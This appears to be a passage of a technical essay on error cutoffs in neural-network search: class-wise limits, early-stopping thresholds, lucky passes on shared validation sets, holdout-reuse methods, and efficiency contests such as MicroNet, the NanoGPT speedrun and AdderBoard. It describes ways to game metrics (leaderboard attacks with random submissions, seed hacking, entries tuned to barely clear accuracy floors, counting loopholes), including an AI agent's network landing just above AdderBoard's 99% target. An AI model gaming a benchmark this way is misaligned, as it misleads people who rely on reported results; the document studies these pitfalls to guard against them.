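| Always "healthy" | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
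| Network A: 20 missed illnesses, 10 false alarms | 3% | 1.1% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Network B: 4 missed illnesses, 46 false alarms | 5% | 4.8% | 8% | 0.62 |

Network B finds 46 of the 50 ill patients, yet it has the same overall error as the constant answer. An overall cutoff of 4% rejects both and keeps network A, which misses 40% of the ill patients. A 10% error limit on each class rejects the constant answer and network A, and keeps network B. The designer of a screening test probably wants that result.

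A minimum kappa would also reject a model that always gives the same answer, since its kappa is always zero, but it hardly distinguishes between the two networks. The designer still has to decide which mistakes matter most.

A separate error limit for each class requires enough examples of the rare class. With 50 ill patients, each missed illness adds two percentage points to that class's error, so a 10% limit allows five misses. One or two lucky answers can then decide whether a network passes, a problem the next section covers. With hundreds of classes, even a good network will probably exceed the limit for some class by chance, so a limit on the average class error is more practical. In the table, that average is 50% for the constant answer, about 21% for network A and 6% for network B.

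### Good candidates that a cutoff rejects

A cutoff can also reject a candidate that would have turned out well. The risk is greatest when the search measures error after brief training.

Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, search for loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. Many possible formulas are useless, so the program first tries each one on a small network for 800 training steps. If the training accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 37%, it rejects the formula and mutates again.

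Formulas that pass go on to a much larger network. To save computing time, the program stops training there if training accuracy hasn't reached 25% after 3,000 steps. The candidate stays in the ranking, with its best validation accuracy so far as its fitness. Morgan and Hougen tuned both limits by hand.

In a short early run, most of the starting formulas failed. The few that worked had little competition, so the population risked settling on them too soon. When selection had only failed formulas to choose from, their offspring were likely to fail too. Morgan and Hougen therefore generated 1,000 starting formulas and kept the best 100. In the main run of 2,000 iterations, 29% of formulas avoided failure on the large network.

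Morgan and Hougen do not report how many good formulas the limits rejected. There is some reason to expect mistakes, because results on the small network predicted results on the large one poorly. When they trained the large network with each of the 30 best formulas from a search on the small network, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But telling a working formula from a useless one should be easier than ranking 30 good ones.

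Claret, Gygax and colleagues (2026) counted the mistakes in *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT*. ES-HyperNEAT is an evolutionary method for designing networks, with 16 adjustable settings in this study. Most combinations of settings produce networks that never do better than guessing. Each trial was a complete evolutionary run of up to 17 generations with one combination, so the cutoff applied to whole runs. The program tested each network on 200 MNIST images, 20 of each digit, so a network that always gave the same answer scored exactly 0.1.

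Claret and colleagues set the threshold using 90 trials that they ran to the end. They labelled the top fifth as successful, which meant a score of about 0.18 or more. Successful trials had typically risen above 0.1 by the third generation, so the researchers tried every possible threshold at that point and chose the one that best separated successes from failures. Their rule stops a trial if the median of its best scores over the first three generations is 0.140 or less.

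They then checked the rule on 180 new trials, letting the stopped ones continue to see how they would have ended.

| | Rule kept the trial | Rule stopped the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeded | 75 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) |
| Trial failed | 14 (false positives) | 83 (true negatives) |

The rule would have lost 8 of the 83 successful trials, all of them slow starters, and saved 41.6% of the computation.

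The share of successes lost depends on the proportion of trials the rule stops. In the check, it had stopped about half of them. In a search where it stopped four trials out of five, the same error rates would mean losing about 29% of the successes, because 9% of a much larger group of stopped trials would be mistakes.

The rule also worked badly late in a search. Claret and colleagues applied it to records of 824 trials from an earlier search that had already concentrated on good settings. It would have kept only 31.1% of the top fifth and stopped the best trial, lowering the highest score from 0.275 to 0.245. They suggest a limit that starts strict and relaxes as the population improves.

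Neither study rewarded small size. In a size-weighted search, the cutoff would probably wrongly reject large networks more often than small ones, because large networks often need longer to train. The search could then end up with small networks partly because the cutoff had removed larger ones that train more slowly.

Laredo and colleagues' results show that a cutoff can wrongly reject small networks too. A 5% error cutoff during the search would have rejected their winning networks at the middle and heaviest size weights, although longer training later raised both above 95% accuracy. One remedy is to use a loose cutoff during the search and apply the intended one after full training.

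### Evidence from searches that use both

No published experiment appears to compare the same size-weighted search with and without an error cutoff. The closest published design is the image-enlarging search by Chu and colleagues, which minimises parameters and operations, maximises image quality and requires every network to reach a minimum quality. They call this minimum essential because it excludes bad models with too few parameters, which would otherwise take up places on the Pareto front. But they don't state the minimum they used or report a run without one, so their claim rests on reasoning or unpublished experience.

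Hsu and colleagues tried both an accuracy cutoff and weighted rewards on the same set of possible networks. The weighted rewards already included accuracy, so the two kinds of search differed in more than the cutoff. Hsu and colleagues also compared the weighted searches by their Pareto fronts and did not count how many networks reached 85% accuracy.

Guo and colleagues come closest to a direct test, though they used response time instead of size. They removed the accuracy condition from their comparison rule and repeated their ImageNet experiment at five time limits.

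| Time limit | With the accuracy condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 78.4% at 80 ms | 73.8% at 74 ms |
| 110 ms | 79.5% at 107 ms | 73.6% at 65 ms |
| 140 ms | 79.8% at 128 ms | 74.3% at 67 ms |
| 170 ms | 80.3% at 167 ms | 73.9% at 70 ms |
| 200 ms | 80.5% at 194 ms | 74.0% at 71 ms |

Without the condition, the search settled on fast networks with about 74% accuracy, even when the limit allowed networks to take almost three times as long to run. These networks were far from trivial, because every network in the search space had five units with at least two layers each.

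The experiment confirms that a search drifts toward models that need little compute when accuracy doesn't count. It is weaker evidence of how much a cutoff would add to a score that already includes accuracy. Guo and colleagues also tested two weighted rewards in the same system, and that comparison is more relevant here. At the 200 ms limit, *MnasNet*'s reward led to 79.5% accuracy and the TuNAS reward to 79.9%, while the rule with a hard limit reached 80.5%. The hard-limit rule also produced a slightly faster network than the TuNAS reward did. In this case, replacing a weighted trade-off with a strict order of priorities did not make the networks worse.

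## Models that pass the cutoff by luck

An error cutoff applies to a network's measured error, which depends on the examples in the validation set. A network whose true error is slightly above the cutoff can pass if those examples are easy for it. Selecting the smallest passing network makes this problem worse, because smaller networks are often less accurate and some of them will have passed by luck.

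### The chance of a false pass

Let $e$ be a network's true error, the share of mistakes it would make on an unlimited supply of similar data. On $n$ randomly drawn validation examples, the number of mistakes varies like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Each example contributes a variance of $e(1-e)$, so the measured error, which is an average over $n$ examples, has a standard error of

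$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

If $n$ is large, the measured error roughly follows a normal distribution around $e$. The chance of passing a cutoff $E_{\max}$ is then

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{E_{\max}-e}{\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Suppose a network's true error is 12%, the cutoff is 10% and there are 1,000 validation examples. The standard error is 1.03 percentage points, so the network passes only if its measured error is at least 1.95 standard errors below its true error, which happens about 2.6% of the time. Among 200 such networks with independent sampling errors, about five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.974^{200}$, or more than 99%. With 10,000 examples, the standard error falls to 0.32 points and the chance that any given network passes is less than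 one in a billion.

| True error | One network, 1,000 examples | Any of 200, 1,000 examples | One network, 10,000 examples | Any of 200, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 30% | over 99% | 5% | over 99% |
| 11% | 16% | over 99% | 0.07% | 13% |
| 12% | 2.6% | over 99% | negligible | negligible |
| 15% | under 0.001% | under 0.1% | negligible | negligible |

A larger validation set therefore limits how far a lucky network's true error can exceed the cutoff, though it doesn't prevent every false pass. Most designers could accept an error of 10.5% instead of 10%.

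A trivial model whose error is far above the cutoff won't pass by luck. With two equally common classes and 1,000 validation examples, a model that always gives the same answer would need a measured error 25 standard errors below its true error of 50% to pass a 10% cutoff. A network that works, but less well than the designer required, is more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a search contains 200 small networks with a true error of 12% and one larger network with a true error of 9%. If the search could measure error exactly, only the larger network would pass. With 1,000 examples, about five of the small networks pass too, and the search selects one of them because it is smaller, so users get a network with 12% error even though its measured error was below 10%.

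### Candidates that share a validation set

The 99% figure assumes that each candidate's luck is independent of the others'. In practice, a search tests every candidate on the same examples, and similar networks tend to fail on the same ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this in entries to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They repeatedly split the final test data in half at random and scored the 50 leading entries on each half. In any one split, most of the 50 did better on the same half.

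Correlation between the candidates' measured errors doesn't change the average number of false passes, which is still about five in 200, but it concentrates them in fewer searches. If the correlation between any two candidates is 0.5, the chance that a search has at least one false pass is about 50%. If all 200 networks make exactly the same mistakes, they all pass or all fail, and the chance is 2.6%.

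Constant models are an example of this extreme case. Suppose 88% of all cases belong to one class, so the trivial baseline is 12%. In a validation set of 1,000 examples, there is about a 1 in 39 chance that at least 90% belong to that class, in which case every model that always predicts that class will pass a 10% cutoff. The designer can prevent this by calculating the trivial baseline on the validation set itself and keeping the cutoff below it.

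For $k$ candidates chosen before anyone looks at the validation data, Blum and Hardt give a bound that holds however correlated the candidates are:

$$P(\text{some measured error is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

A designer needs about 13,000 validation examples to be 99% sure that the measured error rates of all 200 candidates are within two percentage points of their true values. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 900 examples.

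But a search uses each round of validation results to choose later candidates, so those candidates depend on the quirks of the validation set. The bound no longer applies, because it assumes the candidates were chosen in advance.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated random data with 10,000 input variables, none of which had any relation to the two class labels. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. It built a classifier from 500 variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets. The classifier's accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A 40% error cutoff would have accepted it. A classifier chosen without looking at the held-out data would have to score 26 standard errors above 50% by chance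 to do as well.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs only the overall scores, which are also available to a model search. The attacker submits sets of random answers, keeps those that score better than chance and submits their majority vote. After $k$ submissions on a test set of $n$ examples, the apparent gain in accuracy is on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, but accuracy on new data is still 50%.

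Ordinary use seems much less harmful. The photo contest had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and used 3,600 examples for its public ranking. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they compared the public scores with scores on 8,400 private examples. If anything, the leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples. This is only weak reassurance about automated search, which isn't designed to attack its validation set but may test far more candidates than the contestants did.

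### Stricter limits, repeated runs and fresh data

The simplest remedy is to use a stricter cutoff during the search than for final acceptance. In the example with 1,000 validation examples, a search cutoff of 8.4% reduces the chance that at least one of 200 independent networks with 12% true error passes from over 99% to about 5%. The stricter cutoff also rejects more good networks. A network with a true error of 9% would pass a 10% cutoff 87% of the time, but an 8.4% cutoff only about a quarter of the time. The search then has to try more candidates or accept a larger, more accurate network than the final cutoff requires.

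A designer can use both this strict cutoff and the loose one suggested earlier for the search. The loose cutoff, meant to protect networks that learn slowly, applies after brief training, and the strict one applies after full training.

Training also introduces luck because it starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that runs differing only in their random seed needed different numbers of passes through the data to reach the same target. Results for a program that plays Go varied considerably even with the same seed.

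Training a design several times and averaging the results reduces the luck that comes from training, but not the luck that comes from which examples are in the validation set. If training adds a standard deviation of one percentage point to the 1.03 points from the validation set, a single run has a total standard error of 1.43 points. Averaging five runs lowers it to 1.12 points but takes five times as much training, and no number of runs can bring it below 1.03.

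Whether repeated training is worthwhile depends on what the designer will use. If the designer deploys the exact weights the search returns, a lucky training run is a real advantage. The advantage disappears if the designer takes only the structure and retrains it, perhaps on more data.

A fresh test set guards against both lucky validation results and the search's adaptation to the validation set. A winner with a true error of 12% has only a 2.6% chance of passing again on 1,000 new examples. If the designer instead tests all five lucky networks and accepts any that pass, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 12%. The test would also reject a good network with a true error of 9% in 13% of cases.

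The main drawback of a separate test set is that it requires extra data. The test set also loses its value with repeated use, because a designer who changes the search after a finalist fails, then tests the new winner on the same data, is starting to use the test set as a second validation set.

### Limiting what the search learns from held-out data

Some methods help held-out data stay useful for longer by revealing less about it. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for contest rankings, reports a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone who submits many random variations therefore learns very little from small differences between them.

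Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best reported score is at most proportional to about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. If a contest reports every score almost exactly, as Kaggle did, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, which rises much faster with $k$. A second version of the Ladder sets its own margin, based on how much the new entry and the previous best differ from example to example. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, its scores stayed within the range expected by chance. When Blum and Hardt applied it to the photo contest, the rankings barely changed.

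An evolutionary search couldn't use the Ladder as its only source of scores, because the search has to compare many candidates that aren't the best so far. Running several searches at once could also weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Parallel searches that share their results would presumably count as several accounts.

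Thresholdout, one of two versions of Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports the training accuracy, so the user learns only that they were close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out examples.

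In the experiment with the meaningless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points, lower than their proof requires, and the reported accuracy could still be off by up to about four points. That is precise enough to show that a model is guessing at random, but not to distinguish an error of 12% from one of 10%.

Their other version, SparseValidate, is closer to an error cutoff. The user asks yes-or-no questions about the held-out data, such as whether a model's accuracy is above a certain level. The method limits both the total number of questions and the number of yes answers. If a bad model chosen in advance would pass with probability $\beta$, a bad model chosen using earlier answers passes with probability at most $\ell\beta$, where $\ell$ is the number of possible sequences of earlier answers.

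In the case with 10,000 examples, $\beta$ is about $4 \times 10^{-10}$. For the last of 200 questions, a limit of one yes gives $\ell = 201$, and the chance of a false pass is below one in ten million. With a limit of three, it is at most about one in 2,000. With a limit of five, $\ell$ is about 2.6 billion and the bound guarantees almost nothing. With only 1,000 examples, $\beta$ is 2.6%, so even a limit of one yes gives no useful guarantee. A practical approach would be to rank candidates on an ordinary validation set and use a separate, larger set only for a few yes-or-no checks.

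### The one-standard-error rule

Statisticians faced a similar choice between small and accurate models with decision trees, which classify cases through a series of questions, called splits. A tree with no splits (a bare root) is a trivial model because it puts every case in the same class.

Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, describe a widely used program that first grows a large tree and then prunes it. It minimises a cost that combines error and size:

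$$R_{cp}(T) = R(T) + cp \cdot |T| \cdot R(T_1).$$

Here $R(T)$ is the error of tree $T$, $|T|$ is its number of splits, $T_1$ is the bare root and $cp$ is the size weight. The bare root has no splits, so its cost is just its error. A larger tree costs less only if

$$\frac{R(T_1) - R(T)}{R(T_1)} > cp \cdot |T|.$$

Each split must remove, on average, more than a fraction $cp$ of the root's error. At $cp = 1$ this is impossible, because even a perfect tree with one split can only tie with the root, and the program breaks ties in favour of the smaller tree.

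The search can select the root at much lower weights. In one of Therneau and Atkinson's examples, the task is to recognise digits on a faulty display from 200 simulated readings, which also include 17 lights unrelated to the digit. The bare root has an error of 90%. The best single split reduces the root's mistakes by 11.1%, and larger trees gain less per split. The program therefore returns the bare root for any $cp$ above 0.111, even though a tree with nine splits has an estimated error of about 36%. The default $cp$ of 0.01 is far below that level.

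The program uses cross-validation to choose how much to prune the tree. It divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and repeats this until it has tested on every part. The lowest estimated error may be partly luck, so many users follow the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. In the digit example, the lowest error is 0.350 relative to that of a tree with no splits, and the standard error is 0.036. The rule picks a tree with 10 splits and a relative error of 0.372 instead of the lowest-error tree, which has 27 splits.

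However, the rule does not exclude trivial models. Another example in the guide predicts whether prostate cancer will progress in 146 patients, 54 of whom got worse. The lowest relative error is 0.963, from a tree with four splits, and the standard error is 0.107. On these figures, the rule accepts any error up to 1.070, so it selects the tree with no splits, which has an error of 1.000 and predicts "no progression" for everyone.

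Choosing the root may be reasonable in this case, because the best tree makes about 52 mistakes and the root makes 54, which is little evidence that the tree has learned anything. But a noisy estimate can also hide a real improvement. With less data, the standard error grows, so the rule accepts worse models and is more likely to accept a trivial one. If the cutoff had been fixed below the trivial baseline's error, the root would have been rejected and the designer would have known that the search had found no acceptable model.

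Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, tested the rule on linear models, using two real datasets and simulated data for which they knew the right answer. The rule's estimate of the standard error was often poor, and in some settings more than double or less than half the true value. One reason is that the ten rounds of cross-validation train on overlapping data, so their errors aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are.

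The rule was usually better than picking the lowest error when the aim was to find which variables mattered, but it was often worse for prediction. On Boston house prices, the model with the lowest cross-validation error predicted new cases better than the simpler model chosen by the rule in about 52% to 57% of the random splits, and on a set of gene measurements in 56% to 59%. Chen and Yang did not test neural networks, for which the standard error could be better or worse.

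### Races to a target

Contests to train a model as fast as possible face the same problem, with training time in place of size. The fastest entry to reach a fixed loss or accuracy wins. Entrants therefore have an incentive to cut training until the model barely reaches the target, where luck has the most effect on whether it passes.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next piece of text, is 3.28 or lower on a standard set of web text. The rules as of February 2025, which Keller Jordan and colleagues (2024) published in *Modded-NanoGPT*, require enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of $p < 0.01$, so one successful run isn't enough. This significance level means that if the true average were exactly at the target, results this good would occur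 less than 1% of the time.

If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, the average has to be about 3.278 or lower to pass the usual test with ten runs, and about 3.2755 or lower with four. An entrant can therefore do fewer runs by training a slightly better model. The rule applies to the average, so single runs can still miss the target, and about one in six would if the true average were 3.278. Someone who wanted to use a single trained model would have to check that particular model.

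In 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI agents on a version of the speedrun limited to training methods, still required results to clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking", which means trying random seeds until one gives a good result. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest on model size, also required $p < 0.01$, and its guide to record submissions required the loss to improve by at least 0.005 nats.

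A significance test doesn't account for failed attempts that nobody submits. If an entrant tries 50 changes that each leave the true average exactly at the target, the chance that at least one passes at the 1% level is about 39%. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments before a submission that cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2. The failed experiments don't mean the record was luck, and the true average of a model that passed by luck would probably miss the target by very little.

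The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in early 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts it at 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, and a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page (2026) reports 77.34 seconds in June 2026. Every record used the same validation text, so some of the methods may work especially well on that text. Jordan and colleagues concede that this objection is hard to refute. Their best evidence against it is that an October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 model on a separate test of common sense at 40% of the cost of an earlier replication.

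DAWNBench, a contest that ended in 2018, provides more direct evidence. Entrants trained image classifiers on ImageNet until the model's top five guesses included the right answer for 93% of the validation images. For *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), Coleman, Kang and colleagues reran seven leading entries, most of them five times.

Five entries reached the target in every run, one in 80% of runs and another in 60%. Both unreliable entries had trained on small versions of the images first and larger ones later, which saves time but seemed to make the final accuracy less dependable, though two other entries that used this method reached the target every time. Five runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. But if an entry does succeed 60% of the time, it has a 94% chance of at least one success in three attempts, so it would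 usually pass a contest that accepts a single good run.

Coleman and colleagues also checked whether the fast entries had adapted to the validation set. They tested the entries and a normally trained network on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. The normally trained network classified 92.2% correctly, and the contest versions of the same network classified between 91.3% and 92.6% correctly. With that many images, the standard error of each figure is about half a percentage point, so the differences are small enough to be mostly chance.

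This is consistent with the small sampling error on ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation images give a standard error of about 0.1 points at 93% accuracy. The entries that missed the target did so because training varied from run to run, and a larger validation set would not have fixed that.

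## What happened in contests for the smallest or fastest acceptable model

Several public contests rank models by size or the amount of computation they use, but only if they reach a minimum accuracy. This accuracy floor is equivalent to an error cutoff. The entrants are mostly human teams who know the rule, try hard to win and often publish their methods, so the contests show how strong optimisers respond to a cutoff. None of the organisers ran the same contest without a floor, so we can only calculate what the floor prevented.

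### MicroNet, 2019

The MicroNet Challenge, run by researchers from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook, asked for the most efficient network on each of three tasks. The floor was 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 80% on CIFAR-100. The third task was to predict the next word in WikiText-103, a collection of English text, with a perplexity of at most 35. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.)

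Among the entries that qualified, the lowest score won:

$$S = \frac{P}{P_0} + \frac{O}{O_0}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, and $O$ is the average number of arithmetic operations per example. $P_0$ and $O_0$ are the corresponding values for an established network, which therefore scores 2. For CIFAR-100, that network has 36.5 million parameters and needs 10.49 billion operations.

The formula doesn't include accuracy, so without the accuracy floor, a network with no parameters and no operations would score 0 and win every task. It would classify only 1% of CIFAR-100 images and 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly.

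The MicroNet Challenge's final rankings list 55 entries:

| Task | Entries | Missed the floor | Best score | Improvement on the established network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20 | 1 | 0.1295 | 15 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 1 | 0.0044 | about 450 times |
| WikiText-103 | 5 | 0 | 0.0475 | 42 times |

Neither of the two failed entries was an attempt to win with a trivial model. The CIFAR-100 entry was 53.39% accurate and scored 0.1906, about 43 times the winner's score, so it was too large to win as well as too inaccurate to qualify. The ImageNet entry reached 74.962% accuracy, 19 images short of the 37,500 it had to classify correctly, and the MicroNet Challenge's scoring rules apply the floors without rounding. The same team's second entry qualified with a score of 0.5789, compared with 0.5067 for the first, so meeting the floor made the team's score about 14% worse.

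### Entries just above the floor

MicroNet gave no credit for accuracy above the required minimum, so a team that exceeded the minimum could improve its score by trading some of the excess for a smaller or faster model. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2020) describe in *SIPA* how they did this with their entry, which came fourth on CIFAR-100.

They first searched for a small starting network, which reached 73.47% accuracy. Better training methods raised that to 80.47% without adding parameters. They then pruned the network, removing the smallest weights in several rounds, until its accuracy was 80.05%. Pruning lowered accuracy by 0.42 percentage points and the score by 59%, from 0.0150 to 0.0061.

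Lee and colleagues' last step was to add an early exit, an extra branch that lets the network classify easy images without running its later layers. The network takes the exit when its confidence is above a threshold, which they tuned to get the best contest score. The final network scored 0.0058 and classified 8,004 of the 10,000 test images correctly (80.04%), four more than it needed.

Zheng, Yan and Zhang's *MSUNet-v3* lists three entries whose accuracy fell towards the required minimum, from 80.47% to 80.30% and then 80.13%, while their score improved from 0.0171 to 0.0125 and then 0.0108.

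Lower-ranked entries also finished close to the minimum required accuracy, including *MicroNet CIFAR*, *micro net dnw* and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute's entry, whose code is in *neurips 2019 micronet challenge*. The official rankings don't give accuracies for entries that passed, so the table includes only image entries whose teams published their accuracies.

| Entry | Task | Place by score | Accuracy | Correct answers above the minimum |
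|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 80.04% | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, version 3 | CIFAR-100 | 5 | 80.13% | 13 |
| Zheng and colleagues, version 2 | CIFAR-100 | 6 | 80.30% | 30 |
| Zheng and colleagues, version 1 | CIFAR-100 | 7 | 80.47% | 47 |
| Fraunhofer | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 80.13% | 13 |
| *MicroNet CIFAR* | CIFAR-100 | 27 | 80.18% | 18 |
| Fraunhofer | ImageNet | 13 | 75.03% | about 15 |
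| *micro net dnw* | ImageNet | 18 | 75.228% | 114 |

The winner of the language task was at its limit too. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *neurips micronet*, report a test perplexity of 35.0.

An entry with accuracy close to the floor could still place badly. The *MicroNet CIFAR* entry was almost as accurate as the leaders, but its score was about 47 times the winner's. The floor largely determined how accurate the entries were, and how small a team could make a network that accurate depended on its skill.

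These entries followed the rules and did what the organisers had asked. But an entry that scored 80.04% may score below 80% on new images. With 10,000 test images, the standard error at that accuracy is 0.4 percentage points, or 40 images, so all six CIFAR-100 entries in the table are within about 1.2 standard errors of the 80% minimum. The test images were public, and the organisers checked only one trained network per entry, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun requires repeated runs.

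### When accuracy comes all at once

Entries cluster at the minimum accuracy a contest accepts when losing a little accuracy makes a network smaller by a worthwhile amount. That trade isn't possible on every task.

The AdderBoard contest asks for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. Papailiopoulos started the contest in 2026 after giving two AI coding agents the same task and requiring at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters that got every test sum right. Codex trained one with 1,644 parameters and 99.04% accuracy, just above the minimum.

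One contest ranks entries by parameter count alone, provided that they get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. A trivial model that always gave the same answer would fail, because even the best such answer would be right for only about one in ten billion random sums.

By April 2026, the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10, and both were 100% accurate. Of the 19 trained networks on the list, 16 were at least 99.9% accurate and only two were within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy floor. One of those two had 95 parameters, but the same entrant also had a 100% accurate network with 89, so the entrant did not get a smaller network by giving up accuracy. All 21 hand-set networks were perfect or nearly so.

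The likely reason is that addition follows an exact rule, so a network gets either almost everything or very little right, depending on whether it has learned to carry. Papailiopoulos notes that several entrants saw accuracy change sharply at around 800 parameters with earlier designs. In a model search on a task like this, the winner may be far more accurate than the cutoff requires, but the designer can't count on that in advance.

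A shortcut can still exist in a task like this. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, describes a design that would look only at nearby digits. He expected it to fail when three carries occur in a row and to get about 99.5% of random sums right, and he admits to "somewhat hacking the 99% target". (His network has no attention layer, so it wouldn't qualify for AdderBoard anyway.)

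A design that fails on long chains of carries could pass because random sums rarely contain them. But its mistakes would all be of this kind, so someone adding numbers with many carries would see far more than one error in 200. The same problem arises with a rare class.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest and adds ten difficult sums to the 10,000 random ones. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, an entry passes if it gets at least 9,900 of the 10,010 right. A network could therefore fail all ten difficult sums and still qualify by getting 99% of the random ones right. A separate minimum score for the difficult sums would prevent this.

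### What MicroNet's count left out

When all entries must meet the same minimum quality standard, their ranking depends entirely on how the organisers measure size or speed. A team can improve its place by building a better network or by moving some of the storage or computation to a place the organisers don't count.

MicroNet's organisers closed several loopholes in advance. They counted every value a network needed to produce an answer, even if training had not set it. A pruned network's size included the storage needed to record which weights remained. A 32-bit number counted as one parameter and an 8-bit number as a quarter of one, so teams that stored weights less precisely got credit only in proportion to the bits they saved.

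The count left out working memory, which holds intermediate results while a network runs. The organisers acknowledged that it can take more space than the parameters, but they wanted a simple score for the first contest and planned to include working memory later. A MicroNet winner might therefore not fit on a microcontroller.

Some choices that helped in the contest probably used more working memory, which the score didn't count. Lee and colleagues found that enlarging the input images considerably improved accuracy. Larger images require more working memory but no extra parameters. They also require more operations, which the score did count, so the team still incurred some penalty.

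MicroNet counted the average number of operations per image, and the early exit lowered that average by about 5 million while adding about 6,000 parameters. But an image that doesn't take the exit needs more operations than before, because the network has to run the extra branch and then continue. The exit is therefore useful for saving energy over many images, but a drawback when every answer has to arrive within a fixed time.

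The organisers also deliberately allowed one loophole. A team that had not reduced its network's precision could calculate its score as if it had stored the parameters in 16 bits, assuming no loss of accuracy. This lowered the score of the *micro net dnw* entry from 1.25 to 0.846 without changing the network. The organisers reasoned that every team would otherwise have to do the conversion to compete, which was difficult with the software of the time.

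Counting rules could change a score by more than many technical improvements did. Fraunhofer's ImageNet entry officially scored 0.5818 with additions counted at 32 bits, but would have scored 0.4070 with additions counted at 16 bits. Yan and colleagues later found that they had miscounted their own operations, and that their winning language model should have scored 0.0387 instead of 0.0475. The organisers had marked the entry as manually checked. The mistake made the model look worse, so it was clearly an accident, but a mistake in the model's favour could also have gone unnoticed.

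### How many parameters does an adder have?

AdderBoard's models are so small that a single parameter visibly changes the total, which makes counting harder. The rules count each distinct value once, even if the network uses it in several places. They exclude the fixed signals that mark each digit's position, because the paper that introduced the transformer treated them as part of the design.

Entrants have benefited from both rules. The ten-parameter network reuses values and derives some of them from others by algebra. Several of the hand-set networks use a position signal that repeats every 11 places. If the two numbers are padded to ten digits and separated by a plus sign, matching digits are 11 places apart, so the network can use the signal to find which digits to add. These networks rely on the number 11 to match the digits, but it doesn't count towards their size.

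*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how one entrant arrived at a count of 36. The network has 95 nonzero values, but the count listed on AdderBoard leaves out those that only pass a number through unchanged. The entrant estimates that reusing part of the input table would reduce the count to 28, mixing two standard kinds of position signal would reduce it to about 22, and not counting the input table would reduce it to about 12. Sufficiently generous rules could make the count almost arbitrarily small.

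The same network also needs 64-bit precision, because it holds the whole sum in one value and 32-bit numbers are accurate to only about seven digits. AdderBoard counts a 64-bit parameter the same as a 16-bit one. Under MicroNet's rules, higher precision would have worsened the score, at least up to 32 bits.

Entrants and organisers set different limits on what counts as an acceptable model. The entrant whose model had 36 parameters wanted it to still look like a plausible transformer, and so refused to apply position signals in a way that no ordinary transformer does, although this might have saved parameters. Papailiopoulos requires the network to do the calculation: "The model does the work, not the code." The program that runs the network must not contain any steps specific to addition, such as pairing digits or keeping track of the carry. His test is whether someone could load different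 weights and use the same program for another task.

The contest's organizer accepts weights set by hand because they prove that a network of that size can represent addition. He ranks them separately from trained ones because they don't show that training could find such a network. The smallest hand-set network has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one has 62. Anyone running an automated search that trains its candidates should compare the result with the 62-parameter network.

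Paradigm's contest has stricter rules. It counts frozen parameters as well as trainable ones, and most other stored arrays of numbers. The organisers' program controls how the network generates its answer, and automatic checks look for hidden communication between the parts of an entry. But by Paradigm's description, the count still wouldn't include an ordinary number written directly into the code.

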